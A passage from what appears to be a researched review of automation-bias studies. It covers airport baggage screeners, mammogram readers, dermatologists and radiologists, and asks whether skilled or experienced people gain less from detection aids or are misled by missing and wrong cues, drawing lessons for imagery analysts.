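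Students gained about 8 of the 21 points available to them, and screeners gained about 2 of 9. Screeners may have wasted a larger share of the aid's help, but the evidence is weak. With 15 people per condition, a two-point gain could easily have been zero or five, and the three screeners who never switched the aid on lowered their group's average.

Other features of the experiment limit what it can show about analysts. Guns and knives were easy for the screeners to spot, so the aid had less room to help. Chavaillaz and colleagues chose them because students know the shapes. The screeners averaged 46 years of age and the students 26, so age could explain part of any difference in how they used the software. The screeners were skilled but had at most three years in the job, so we can learn little from them about an analyst with twenty years' experience. The aid never missed a target, so the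 experiment did not cover misses, such as a launcher under trees with no box around it.

### Targets that are hard for experts too

Explosives are a better test because a block without wires or a detonator can look like any other lump of organic material. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) tested working screeners at two airports with an aid that marked possible explosives. Experienced screeners were already good at spotting complete bombs, and the aid improved only their detection of bare explosives. For screeners with less than a year in the job, the aid substantially improved detection of both.

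In Sterchi's thesis, however, only inexperienced screeners got better at finding bombs, which were recognisable, when they could overrule the aid. Neither group made good use of the aid for bare explosives, which were not recognisable. Detection of these improved only when screeners could not overrule the aid, so that every bag it flagged went for a further search. The screeners at the two airports also differed in how familiar they were with such aids, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of experience.

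One study trained people to raise their skill, rather than comparing people whose skill already differed. CASRA's *Science & Security March 2017* (2017), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes 67 Dutch and Swiss customs staff who searched X-ray images of cargo. Those in the training groups agreed to two 15-minute sessions a week for four months, with or without an aid that found 75 percent of hidden cigarettes, weapons and drugs. Training improved detection, but the aid helped about as much afterwards as before.

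This seems to contradict the idea that skilled people gain less, but eight or nine hours of practice does not make someone an expert. The group with the aid also had four months to learn how to use it, which may have offset any loss. A second aid, which marked anomalies in the container's structure, helped officers find more goods hidden in the walls but led them to miss more in the freight.

The later airport experiments mostly compare the same kind of screener on easier and harder targets. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners with three simulated aids. A good aid helped a lot on targets that screeners detected less well unaided, but they gained little on targets they already detected well and confidently. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) reports that these screeners found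 between 79 and 88 percent of complete bombs whichever aid they had, including one that cued only 21 percent of explosives. With an aid that cued 86 percent, they ignored about half of its correct cues on bare explosives.

Compliance in that experiment closely followed the share of cues that were correct. Screeners accepted 48 percent of cues when half were correct, and 28 or 32 percent when three in ten were. This match may not reflect well-judged trust, because someone who recognised every explosive and dismissed every false cue would produce almost the same figures. CASRA itself suggests that screeners complied more on complete bombs because they could see the bombs.

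The aid also missed targets in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022). The 98 screeners looked for bombs built into laptops and other electronics, which hide the telltale wires. One group had no aid and saw the electronics in separate trays. Two groups had an aid that cued 12 of the 16 bombs. One of these groups also saw the electronics in trays, and the other saw them inside packed bags.

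| | Electronics in trays | Electronics in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cues accepted | 58% | 46% |
| False cues accepted | 13% | 8% |
| Unmarked bombs missed | 60% | 82% |

The professional screeners rejected about half of the correct cues and also missed most of the bombs that the aid had missed. These figures imply that they found about 54 percent of the bombs in trays and 39 percent in bags. Searching every cued item by hand, as Huegli and colleagues recommend, would have caught 75 percent. Imagery analysts probably have no equally easy way to check a detection directly.

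The researchers blamed the missed bombs on over-reliance on the aid, but here too a lack of skill could also explain the misses. A screener who cannot recognise a bomb inside a laptop will clear the bag even when working without an aid. Showing over-reliance would require comparing these screeners with unaided ones on the same four unmarked bombs, but the analysis of reliance covered only the groups with the aid.

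A later experiment suggests that recognisability matters a great deal. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 screeners whose aid again cued 75 percent of the bombs, but these bombs were not hidden in electronics. Screeners found 90 to 93 percent of them. Even if they accepted every correct cue, they must have found at least 60 percent of the bombs the aid missed. Professionals can evidently keep searching successfully without a cue when they know how to recognise the target.

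Miscues, in which the aid marked a harmless object in a bag that held a gun or a knife, still did some harm. The aid was built to find explosives, and it made these errors in two of the three groups. Those groups found about 8 percentage points fewer knives than the group whose aid gave false cues only on harmless bags. In the group where every wrong cue was a miscue, half of the knife bags had one. If miscues reduced detection only in those bags, they reduced it there by about 16 points. Screeners knew that miscues could happen, had practised with feedback, and accepted few of them. So a person who recognises that the aid has marked a harmless object may still miss a weapon elsewhere in the bag. Huegli and colleagues call for a comparison of experienced and inexperienced screeners on these errors.

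## Mammogram readers whose accuracy fell on difficult cancers

Skilled airport screeners gained little from a detection aid, but on average they did no worse with it. The main evidence that an aid can lower skilled people's accuracy comes from breast screening, where specialists examine breast X-rays (mammograms) and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests.

*Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) describes a trial of a commercial aid at five English screening centres. Fifty readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians) each read the mammograms of 180 women twice, with and without the aid, in random order and at least a week apart. Sixty of the women had cancer. Routine screening had found 40 of these cancers and missed the other 20, though an expert panel later judged that readers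 should have caught them.

All 50 readers were professionals who read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. The trial therefore compares stronger experts with weaker ones, so its results apply more to differences within a team of imagery analysts than to differences between analysts and recruits.

The aid printed its cues, which mammography papers call prompts, on a paper copy of the images. The researchers told readers to study the films as usual before looking at the cues, which were meant only to draw attention to an area, not to help classify it. Of the 120 women without cancer, 99 had at least one false cue.

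On average, readers recalled about 78 percent of the women with cancer and cleared about 84 percent of those without it, with or without the aid's cues. The original analysis found no evidence that the aid affected able and less able readers differently. Taylor and colleagues then tested 35 readers on a set that favoured the aid. It included 44 cancers that a reader had once missed, chosen partly because the software cued them. Even then, the readers recalled only 81 percent of cancers with the aid, up from 78 percent without it, and the true change could have been anything from zero to six points.

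Gains and losses can cancel out, leaving an average of zero. To look for such effects, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, split the trial's readings by whether the software had been right.

| Share of readings that were wrong | Without aid | With aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly cued | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Cancer, not correctly cued | 57.1% | 59.4% |
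| No cancer, no cues | 15.5% | 9.7% |
| No cancer, false cues | 18.9% | 20.0% |

The percentages above follow the paper's text, as its table of raw counts seems to swap the two conditions for cancers. Every change was in the direction of the software's output, but only the fall in false recalls of women with no cues was statistically significant.

Readers also changed their answers between the two sessions for 14 percent of the cancers. When the software had cued the cancer correctly, 147 of these changes were for the better and 113 for the worse. When it had not, 73 were for the better and 89 for the worse. The difference between those ratios suggests that the cues had some influence (p = 0.03), but most of the changes were probably ordinary inconsistency. Inconsistent readers can appear to gain or lose from an aid that has no effect.

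### Skill, difficulty and two models

In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the same readings to see whether the aid's effect depended on both the reader's skill and the difficulty of the cancer.

The difficulty of a cancer, d, is the share of readers who missed it without the aid. Eighteen of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of zero because all 50 readers recalled them. The average difficulty was 0.24.

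A reader's skill, s, is the share of cancers the reader recalled without the aid minus the share of healthy women the reader recalled by mistake. A reader who recalled 80 percent of the cancers and 20 percent of the healthy women would score 0.60. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76 and averaged 0.57. Readers differed more in their false recalls than in the cancers they found, so a high score here largely means that a reader recalled few healthy women.

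The next step was to fit two logistic regressions, which are models that predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. One predicted the chance that a reader of skill s would recall a cancer of difficulty d without the aid, and the other predicted the same chance with it. The researchers did not choose the form of the models in advance. They let a stepwise procedure add and remove terms, including squares, cubes and products of skill and difficulty, until no change gave a better balance between fit and simplicity. Both final models contained products of the two, so the effect of skill depended on the difficulty of the cancer. The estimated impact of the aid is the difference between the two predictions:

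impact(d, s) = p_with aid(d, s) − p_without aid(d, s)

The chance of a recall rose from 66 to 75 percent for a reader with a skill of 0.51 and a cancer that 28 percent of readers missed. It fell from 74 to 51 percent for the best reader in the trial and a cancer that half the readers missed.

Povyakalo and colleagues then mapped the aid's impact for every combination of reader skill and cancer difficulty, and used the map to divide the readers at a skill of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. Finally, they compared the groups using the raw readings. With the aid, the 44 less discriminating readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), and the six most discriminating readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones (95 percent confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

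The two percentages cover different numbers of readings. Forty-four readers and 45 cancers make 1,980 readings, so a gain of 1.6 points is about 32 more cancers recalled. Six readers and 15 cancers make 90 readings, so a loss of 14.5 points is about 13 fewer. Across all readers and cancers, there were 17 fewer misses with the aid, so the changes in the remaining combinations (the six readers on easier cancers and the 44 on difficult ones) must have roughly cancelled out. The aid may have harmed the best readers' performance on the hardest cancers even though, in this sample, readers recalled slightly more cancers overall with it.

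### Did silence reassure the best readers?

The same cancers were difficult for both the readers and the software. The table shows the share of cancers that readers recalled without the aid and the share that the software cued correctly.

| | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating readers | 90% | 29% |
| 6 most discriminating readers | 92% | 40% |
| Software | 82% | 27% |

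The software failed to mark many of the cancers that readers missed unaided. Because of these shared errors, readers would have recalled only 10.5 percentage points more of the cancers even if they had accepted every correct cue and otherwise kept to their unaided decisions.

It also suggests how the aid might have done harm. The software correctly cued only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers. A good reader might notice something faint, see that the software had not marked it, and decide to let it go. (The count of four is not certain. It implies 41 correctly cued cancers in all, while other tables in the paper give 45, so the true figure could be as high as eight.)

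Alberdi and colleagues watched readers at work and report that the readers sometimes took the absence of a cue as evidence against a recall, although the software was not designed for that. Readers also formed expectations about what the software would and wouldn't mark, and often predicted its cues.

It was reasonable for readers to rely on the absence of cues. When most healthy women have false cues, a mammogram without any is unusual, and in this trial it was more likely than the others to be normal. Readers made 61 fewer false recalls of healthy women whose mammograms had no cues, but they also missed 18 more of the cancers that the software had not correctly cued. Whether the fewer false recalls justify the additional missed cancers depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, as with missed launchers and false reports.

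A later study, *CAD in mammography* (2008), examined individual areas of the mammograms, which is a better test because a woman can have a false cue in one place and an unmarked cancer in another. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues used the readers' original paper reports to record which areas each reader had marked and how suspicious they had thought them. They concentrated on the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. With the aid, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to judge a cancer area suspicious when it was correctly cued, and 3.7 points less likely when it was not. Both changes were statistically significant, so the lack of a correct cue did affect the readers as a whole.

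The absence of prompts doesn't easily explain why the loss fell mainly on the best readers. In the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues reason that weaker readers had little to lose because they seldom recognised the difficult cancers anyway. But the 44 weaker readers recalled these cancers 29 percent of the time, for a total of 193 recalls. The six best readers lost more than a third of their recalls of difficult cancers. If the weaker readers had lost the same proportion, they would have made about 70 fewer recalls, but the trial's totals allow for a loss of only about 23. Either the best readers were unusually responsive to the absence of prompts, or something else contributed to their loss.

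The model results are also evidence against the idea that the software's silence on some cancers caused the losses. When Povyakalo and colleagues fitted the models separately to cancers the software had cued correctly, the largest predicted loss was 43 percentage points, again for the best reader and for cancers of medium difficulty. Silence cannot explain that loss, because the software had marked these cancers. For cancers it had not cued correctly, the largest predicted loss was only 16 points. However, the 43-point figure comes from the extreme edge of the model, where there is one reader and only a few cancers, so its size means little. The researchers' direct comparisons of raw readings also found no significant effect on the best readers for either group of cancers, so these numbers do not firmly support either explanation.

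Alberdi and colleagues suggest several ways in which an aid could reduce recalls of cancers that it has cued:

- A reader who sees three obviously false cues may take the fourth, correct one less seriously.
- Examining false cues takes time and attention away from the rest of the image.
- A reader who knows that cues are coming may demand more evidence in the first look, expecting the software to catch anything that matters.

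These would all be more damaging to someone who could find the cancer unaided. They remain conjectures because nobody has tested them separately on readers of different skill.

### Readers given many wrong cues

A more direct test of how missing cues affect readers needs many cancers that the software has missed, and the original trial had only about 15. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled a new set of 60 cases. Half had cancer, and the software had missed 20 of those 30 cancers. It had placed no cues on nine of them and had marked only harmless areas on the other 11, an error that airport researchers would call a miscue.

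Twenty readers from the earlier trial read the set with the aid. The researchers designed the set to look like the earlier one and did not tell the readers that the software would do much worse on it. The readers recalled only 52 percent of the cancers. Because this was so low, the researchers recruited 19 other readers to read the same cases without the aid, and those readers recalled 68 percent.

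| Share of correct decisions | Without aid (19 readers) | With aid (20 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly cued | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, cues only elsewhere | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no cues | 46% | 21% |
| No cancer, false cues | 87% | 92% |
| No cancer, no cues | 88% | 94% |

The readers with the aid may have been less accurate on difficult cancers because they were more cautious about recalling women, rather than because wrong output misled them. They recalled fewer women in every category, including those with correctly cued cancers, where the aid should have helped. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results.

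The criterion, which is higher when readers are more cautious, helps to separate the two possibilities. On mammograms with false cues and no correct one, the calculated criterion was 0.36 for the group without the aid and 0.67 for the group with it. On mammograms with no cues, it was 0.64 and 1.18. The aided group was therefore more cautious in both cases, by about 0.3 when there were only false cues and by more than 0.5 when there were none. A general difference in caution between the groups would not make the gap larger on mammograms without cues, so this increase is the best evidence in these studies that experts rely on the absence of cues.

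Qualifications do not explain the result either, since more of the aided readers were radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19 unaided readers). Some of the cancers were probably invisible. Six experienced readers reviewed the set afterwards, and the researchers used their judgements to reclassify six cancers as undetectable. The difference remains large without those six, with aided readers recalling 33 percent of the cancers that had no cues and unaided readers recalling 54 percent.

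Most of the aided readers had probably not realised how badly the software was performing. Only ten returned a questionnaire, but four of them thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five thought the cues were more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer were distracting. These readers were experts who had used the aid before, but its misses were hard to notice because nothing on the screen marked a missed cancer. Without feedback on the cases, they had no easy way to learn that the absence of a cue had become less reliable evidence that a mammogram was normal.

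The experiment supports the idea that the absence of an automated detection can mislead professionals. Because it did not compare readers by skill, it does not show whether the most skilled readers are misled most.

### How much of the loss was luck?

The claim about the best readers depends on a reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues, and there are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect it reports. They called their analysis exploratory. They searched for a model that fitted the data, then used its results to place two cut-offs where the estimated effect of the aid seemed to change from good to bad. Comparing the groups on either side of those cut-offs was bound to show a difference. The confidence interval of 3.4 to 25.7 points does not account for this, so the real uncertainty is greater. A fair test would fix the two cut-offs in advance and apply them to new readers.

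The statistical models seem less of a worry. The stepwise procedure had kept different terms in the models for readings with and without the aid, so some of the estimated impact could have come from the shapes of the two curves. Povyakalo and colleagues found much the same pattern when they modelled the changed decisions directly and when they fitted a model with all the terms. But these checks used the same readings, so they could not show whether the pattern would appear in another sample.

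The group that lost accuracy was also small, with only six readers. They made thirteen fewer recalls in total, about two each, and one or two unusual sessions could have produced much of that drop.

Choosing the six readers with the highest unaided scores exaggerates their loss in accuracy because of regression to the mean. A reader's unaided score reflects both skill and luck on the day. These six were probably luckier than average in that session and would have done worse in another one, with or without an aid.

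Selecting the difficult cancers biases the result in the opposite direction. Many unaided readers had missed these cancers, perhaps partly by bad luck, so readers would tend to recall slightly more of them in another session, which would hide a loss in accuracy. This is probably the smaller of the two effects, because the cancers ranged from ones that everybody found to ones that almost nobody did, while the readers' scores were so close that luck could easily change their order.

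The published figures suggest that luck could explain at most about ten of the 13 recalls of difficult cancers that the six readers lost with the aid. Without the aid, they recalled 40 percent of these cancers and the other readers recalled 29 percent. If that whole lead had been luck, the six would have dropped to 29 percent in another session, losing about ten recalls. But it seems likely that they were better than their colleagues at finding difficult cancers, in which case luck explains less of the loss. Judging by how often readers changed their answers between sessions, luck accounted for about a third of the variation in their skill scores. Some of the loss was therefore probably luck, and some may have been a real effect of the aid.

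Povyakalo and colleagues responded to this objection in their paper. They found no significant correlation between readers' skill scores and the share of cancers they had recalled unaided (p = 0.08), and concluded that regression to the mean had not greatly affected the results. This is partly convincing, because if the top six ranked highest mainly because they made few false recalls, part of their luck was with healthy women and would not inflate their later loss on cancers. But a p-value of 0.08 among 50 readers is weak evidence that no correlation exists, and the six did recall more cancers than the others, 79 percent compared with 75.

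In the 2008 study of individual areas, Alberdi and colleagues calculated each reader's skill and each area's difficulty from the sessions with and without the aid combined, so a reader who had been lucky in the unaided session was no more likely to enter the top group than one who had been lucky in the aided session. The best 10 to 20 percent of readers were still significantly more likely to miss cancer areas of medium difficulty when they had the aid, even though the software had cued those areas correctly.

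This analysis makes it harder to dismiss the finding as regression to the mean or to attribute it to silence. But it used the same 50 readers and sessions, so it isn't a replication. If those few readers happened to perform unusually badly with the aid, both analyses would show it.

In a conference report on the same study, the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope said Alberdi's results also suggested that better readers were less likely to change their answers because of incorrect marks. One would expect this of skilled readers, and it fits the narrower claim that good readers may be better at rejecting false cues but still do worse in other ways with the aid switched on.

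### Evidence from other readers

Independent studies support the effect of absent cues better than the effect of skill. Alberdi and colleagues describe two such studies in their handbook chapter. Taplin and colleagues had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without an aid. With the aid, the radiologists recalled more of the visible cancers that the software marked and fewer of those it did not. Zheng and colleagues showed seven radiologists the same mammograms with no cues and with four sets of cues of varying quality. When the cues were worse, the radiologists missed more cancers in unmarked areas.

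Other studies had different results. Gilbert, McGee and colleagues (2005) concluded in *The Effect of CAD Prompts on Reader Behaviour*, an evaluation within the British screening programme, that missing cues did not adversely influence radiologists. They thought that looking at a mammogram again might itself improve performance. According to AuntMinnie's *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance*, radiologists in a study by Cole and colleagues of two software aids for digital mammograms kept the same cancer rating in about 98 percent of cases after the software's input. Average accuracy hardly changed, though 8 of the 29 sets of individual results improved significantly.

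The timing of the cues might explain part of the disagreement. A reader who has to commit to a rating before seeing any cues has already searched the whole image, so a missing cue can change only the final judgement. A reader who sees the cues from the start can also use them to decide where to look. Most imagery software draws its boxes as soon as the picture opens, so a missing box would have more opportunity to mislead the analyst.

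The overlap between human and machine errors also varies. Ridley (2009), in *CAD can boost double reading detection rate*, reported on a Norwegian study in which two people read each mammogram. The software correctly marked 23 of the 24 cancers that only one reader had found. It also marked 26 of 29 visible cancers that one or both readers had missed and that doctors diagnosed later. An aid like this can help a skilled reader much more than one that fails to mark three-quarters of the difficult cases. But the two studies are not quite comparable, because a cancer that one of two readers has found is likely to be easier to detect than one that most of 50 readers have missed.

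The closest parallel for the effect of skill itself comes from outside medicine, in a study of spelling and grammar checkers by Galletta and colleagues that the handbook chapter also reviews. When the software failed to flag an error, performance suffered more among people with better verbal skills than among those with weaker ones. The more skilled people had more ability to lose, and perhaps left the proofreading to the software. Proofreading is very different from reading images, but it also involves a skilled person, an aid that marks possible targets, and a target the aid fails to mark.

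Studies of newer AI advice mostly measure how much radiologists gain from it, and two have conflicting results on whether unaided skill predicts the gain. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), among 227 radiologists, those who were more accurate unaided improved less. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* measured unaided and aided performance on separate sets of patients, which avoids regression to the mean. With this design, radiologists' unaided error poorly predicted how much the AI would help or harm them, and those who were better without it generally remained better with it.

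## Physicians given correct and incorrect AI advice, by experience

The English mammogram trial tested only practising professionals. Studies of newer medical AI cover a much wider range of experience, and their results conflict on whether experience protects people from wrong advice. Unlike in the mammogram trial, the software in most of these studies suggests what an abnormality is or how suspicious it looks, much as a detector might label a vehicle "launcher", and often doesn't show where to look.

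### Planted errors in mammograms

The best-known evidence for partial protection is a German study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

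| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average time reading mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | 10.8 years |
| Correct ratings, right advice | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct ratings, wrong advice | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

The group sizes and experience figures come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Experience made a large difference to accuracy when the AI advice was wrong, but almost none when it was right. Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with incorrect advice.

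The inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the other two groups to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. Such a suggestion is the closest thing in this experiment to a false cue, so the result supports the idea that experience helps people reject false cues.

Nobody read the mammograms without advice, which makes the size of the harm hard to judge. The drop from 82 to 46 percent combines the help that the very experienced radiologists got from right suggestions with the harm that wrong ones did. A simple model can separate the two. Suppose a radiologist copies the suggestion with probability f and otherwise answers alone, with accuracy a. Then:

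correct with right advice = f + (1 − f) · a

correct with wrong advice = (1 − f) · a

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves f, and a follows from it.

| Estimates from the model | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions copied | 60% | 57% | 37% |
| Accuracy without advice | 49% | 57% | 72% |
| Gain from right advice | 30 points | 24 points | 10 points |
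| Loss from wrong advice | 30 points | 32 points | 26 points |

By these estimates, wrong advice lowered the very experienced radiologists' accuracy nearly as much as the beginners'. The very experienced radiologists copied suggestions less often, but each wrong one they copied reduced their accuracy more, because they would usually have been right without it. The model assumes that the two sets of mammograms were equally difficult and that radiologists copied right and wrong suggestions equally often. If the very experienced radiologists spotted some of the wrong suggestions, their accuracy fell by less than the estimated 26 points.

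If the percentages for correct advice apply to the 28 correctly advised mammograms among the last 40, the inexperienced radiologists rated 62 percent of the 40 correctly and the very experienced ones 71 percent. Radiologists who copied every AI suggestion would have been right on 70 percent. As with the airport screeners, the very experienced group did about as well as the software, and the inexperienced group would have done better by copying it.

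The inexperienced radiologists gave median ratings of nine out of ten for the AI's accuracy and two out of ten for their own skill. Dratsch and colleagues thought that this low confidence might have made them more vulnerable. But the radiologists did not necessarily trust the system too much, because someone who expects to be right half the time and has just seen ten sensible suggestions in a row has good reason to defer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated and therefore treats the results as a measure of how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a working tool.

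### Skin lesions and confident experts

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger study of 302 people from 41 countries, mostly dermatologists and dermatology trainees. Each participant diagnosed batches of 28 magnified skin images, choosing among seven possible diagnoses. They answered first alone and then with one of several kinds of support, so the researchers could record when they changed their minds. The most useful kind displayed the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses. It raised average accuracy from 63.6 to 77.0 percent, about the same as the accuracy of the AI's own top choice (77.7 percent on average across the seven diagnoses).

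The least experienced participants gained the most. They changed 26 percent of their first diagnoses, while the experts changed 15 percent. But the overall correlation between experience and gain was weak, at −0.18, so experience accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in gains.

The effect of the AI's advice also depended on participants' confidence, which Tschandl and colleagues inferred from answer time, taking faster answers as more confident. When experts were unsure, the AI's probabilities improved their accuracy by 13 points. When they were confident, the probabilities made no difference (−0.7 points, plus or minus about six), because confident experts were usually right already. Confident experts who disagreed with the AI's top choice switched to another diagnosis 30 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for unsure ones. The least experienced participants tended to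 accept advice that contradicted them even when they were confident.

In a second experiment with 155 participants, the researchers corrupted some of the advice by taking images the AI had diagnosed correctly and swapping the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest. The median participant gained 9.5 points with normal advice and lost 6.3 with corrupted advice. All five experience groups did worse with the corrupted advice, including participants with more than ten years' experience. But only 14 people had that much experience, and each test contained only two corrupted images, so the experiment is better evidence that experts can be misled than that they are misled as much as beginners.

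The six-point loss is small compared with the estimates for the German radiologists. A diagnosis picked at random is often implausible, and so easier to reject than a plausible neighbouring category. People had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice.

Reviews of other skin-cancer studies also found that AI helps non-specialists more than dermatologists. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies, found the smallest improvement among dermatologists and the largest among other clinicians, such as family doctors. According to earlier reviews cited in *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), AI raised the share of cancers found from 65 to 92 percent for generalists and from 84 to 86 percent for expert dermatologists. But with AI, generalists also correctly cleared 6 percentage points fewer of the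 harmless lesions, so some of their gain came from a lower threshold for calling a lesion cancerous. These results don't show that dermatologists used the advice badly, because novices would gain more than experts even if both used it perfectly.

### Experience that predicted little

The strongest evidence against using experience as a predictor comes from a study of chest X-rays, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024). In it, 140 radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a fractured rib, on a scale from 0 to 100. They read some cases with the AI's probabilities on screen and some without. The study treated the average estimate of five specialists as the truth. It measured a radiologist's error as the distance from that average, and the gain from AI as how much it reduced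 that error.

Of these radiologists, 136 answered questions about their background. The researchers tested whether the gain depended on having more than six years' experience, being a chest specialist, or having used AI tools. None of the three reliably predicted it. The researchers then used a model combining all three to divide the radiologists into two groups. Those predicted to gain less gained 0.09 points, and those predicted to gain more gained 0.07.

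AI affected the radiologists differently, but their experience did not predict who benefited. When the researchers divided them into halves by their actual gains, after correcting for chance, one half improved by 0.47 points and the other got worse by 0.36.

The accuracy of the AI's advice was a much better predictor of whether it helped. AI probabilities within 20 points of the truth reduced radiologists' errors by an average of 0.7 points, while those more than 80 points off increased errors by 17 points. The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Probabilities that were 20 to 40 points too high worsened radiologists' estimates by about 3 points, while those too low by the same amount improved them by nearly as much. This may be because radiologists guessed too high on their own and the low figures corrected them, but Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mental mechanism from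 these results.

### How both results can be right

The chest X-ray study examined who gained from the AI overall, while the mammogram experiment measured how well people with different levels of experience handled wrong advice. Someone can be good at rejecting the AI's rare mistakes without gaining noticeably more from it on average.

The chest X-ray study contained about 215,000 probability estimates. The AI was within 20 points of the truth for 82 percent of them and more than 80 points off for only 371. The average gain was a little under 0.1 points, so the larger AI errors must have cancelled out about half a point of benefit from the accurate predictions. If experienced radiologists had avoided half of that harm, their average gain would have been about a quarter of a point higher. The margin of error for each group was about 0.3 points, so experience could have given substantial protection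 against wrong advice and this analysis would probably have missed it.

The studies also covered different ranges of experience. The German beginners had read mammograms for five months on average, and the most experienced group for more than ten years. The chest X-ray study divided practising radiologists at six years of experience, so someone with five years counted as less experienced. If most of the protection comes from learning the basics of the job, a comparison among people who have already learned them will show little effect of experience. A team of qualified imagery analysts may be more like the chest X-ray sample.

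The two studies also scored answers differently. For the German radiologists, choosing the category next to the correct one counted as wrong, and the researchers could plant as many tempting mistakes as they wanted. The chest X-ray radiologists gave graded answers, mostly about absent findings, where AI advice had little room to help or harm. Using the AI's natural errors is more realistic, but those errors probably occur on harder images, so the effect of the advice is hard to separate from the difficulty of the case.

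Measurement noise can hide a real link between experience and the gain from AI, or create a false link between skill and that gain. Each radiologist in the larger part of the chest X-ray study read only 30 cases with AI and 30 without, so individual gains were imprecise. If the true correlation between experience and gain had been −0.18, as in the skin study, a sample of 136 would have had at best about an even chance of detecting it. Splitting the radiologists into two groups at six years of experience made detection less likely.

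The false link comes from regression to the mean. Let u be a person's true unaided error, a their true error with AI, and e the luck in their unaided score. If the same cases supply both measurements, the slope between unaided error and gain is

slope = [Cov(u − a, u) + Var(e)] / [Var(u) + Var(e)]

The first term in the numerator is the real relationship, and Var(e) is the contribution of luck. If skill has no bearing on the gain, the first term is zero, but the slope still equals luck's share of the variation in unaided scores. When Yu and colleagues deliberately analysed the data this way, instead of using separate cases as in their main analysis, they got a significant slope of 0.31. Luck alone would produce that slope if it made up 31 percent of the variation.

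This problem affects studies that sort people by their unaided scores, such as the older mammography reanalysis. It cannot explain the German mammogram results or the skin results, because a lucky session doesn't change how many years a person has worked. So it seems likely that experience gives some protection against wrong advice, but that years in the job are a weak predictor of how much a person will gain from a reasonably accurate aid.

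### Newer studies of right and wrong advice

Some studies from 2025 and 2026 fill gaps in the earlier work, though most had very few readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) included the unaided comparison that the German experiment lacked. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in the blood vessels as an aneurysm, which is a bulge in an artery. These marks fully counted as false cues because they pointed to a place in the image.

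| Readings that correctly called a falsely marked scan normal | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

All three groups did about equally well without the AI, so the difference between them when they used it is not simply due to skill at reading these scans. This is the clearest sign in the medical studies that experience can help people resist false cues. But judging by the counts, each group had only three readers, so one unusually stubborn or trusting person could change the result.

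Pesapane and colleagues (2026) found a smaller difference in an Italian experiment, as reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly moved 30 percent of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw a wrong recommendation before making up their minds, the least experienced pair followed it in 25 of 60 decisions (41.7 percent) and the most experienced pair in 18 of 60 (30.0 percent). Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

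The experiment also varied when the advice appeared. Radiologists followed wrong advice 36 percent of the time when they saw it first, and they changed an already correct answer 34 percent of the time when they saw wrong advice afterward. Committing to an answer first therefore gave little protection, which makes it less likely that the order of advice explains the small losses in the skin study. It also counts against the idea that an analyst who searches the image before seeing any boxes will be safe from false ones. However, Pesapane's readers judged how suspicious an image was and did not have to search for a target the software had missed.

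Radiologists followed wrong recommendations about half as often when heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI. They saw the heatmaps in the last of three sessions, after reading every mammogram twice, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Even with the heatmaps, the two most experienced radiologists followed about one in six wrong recommendations.

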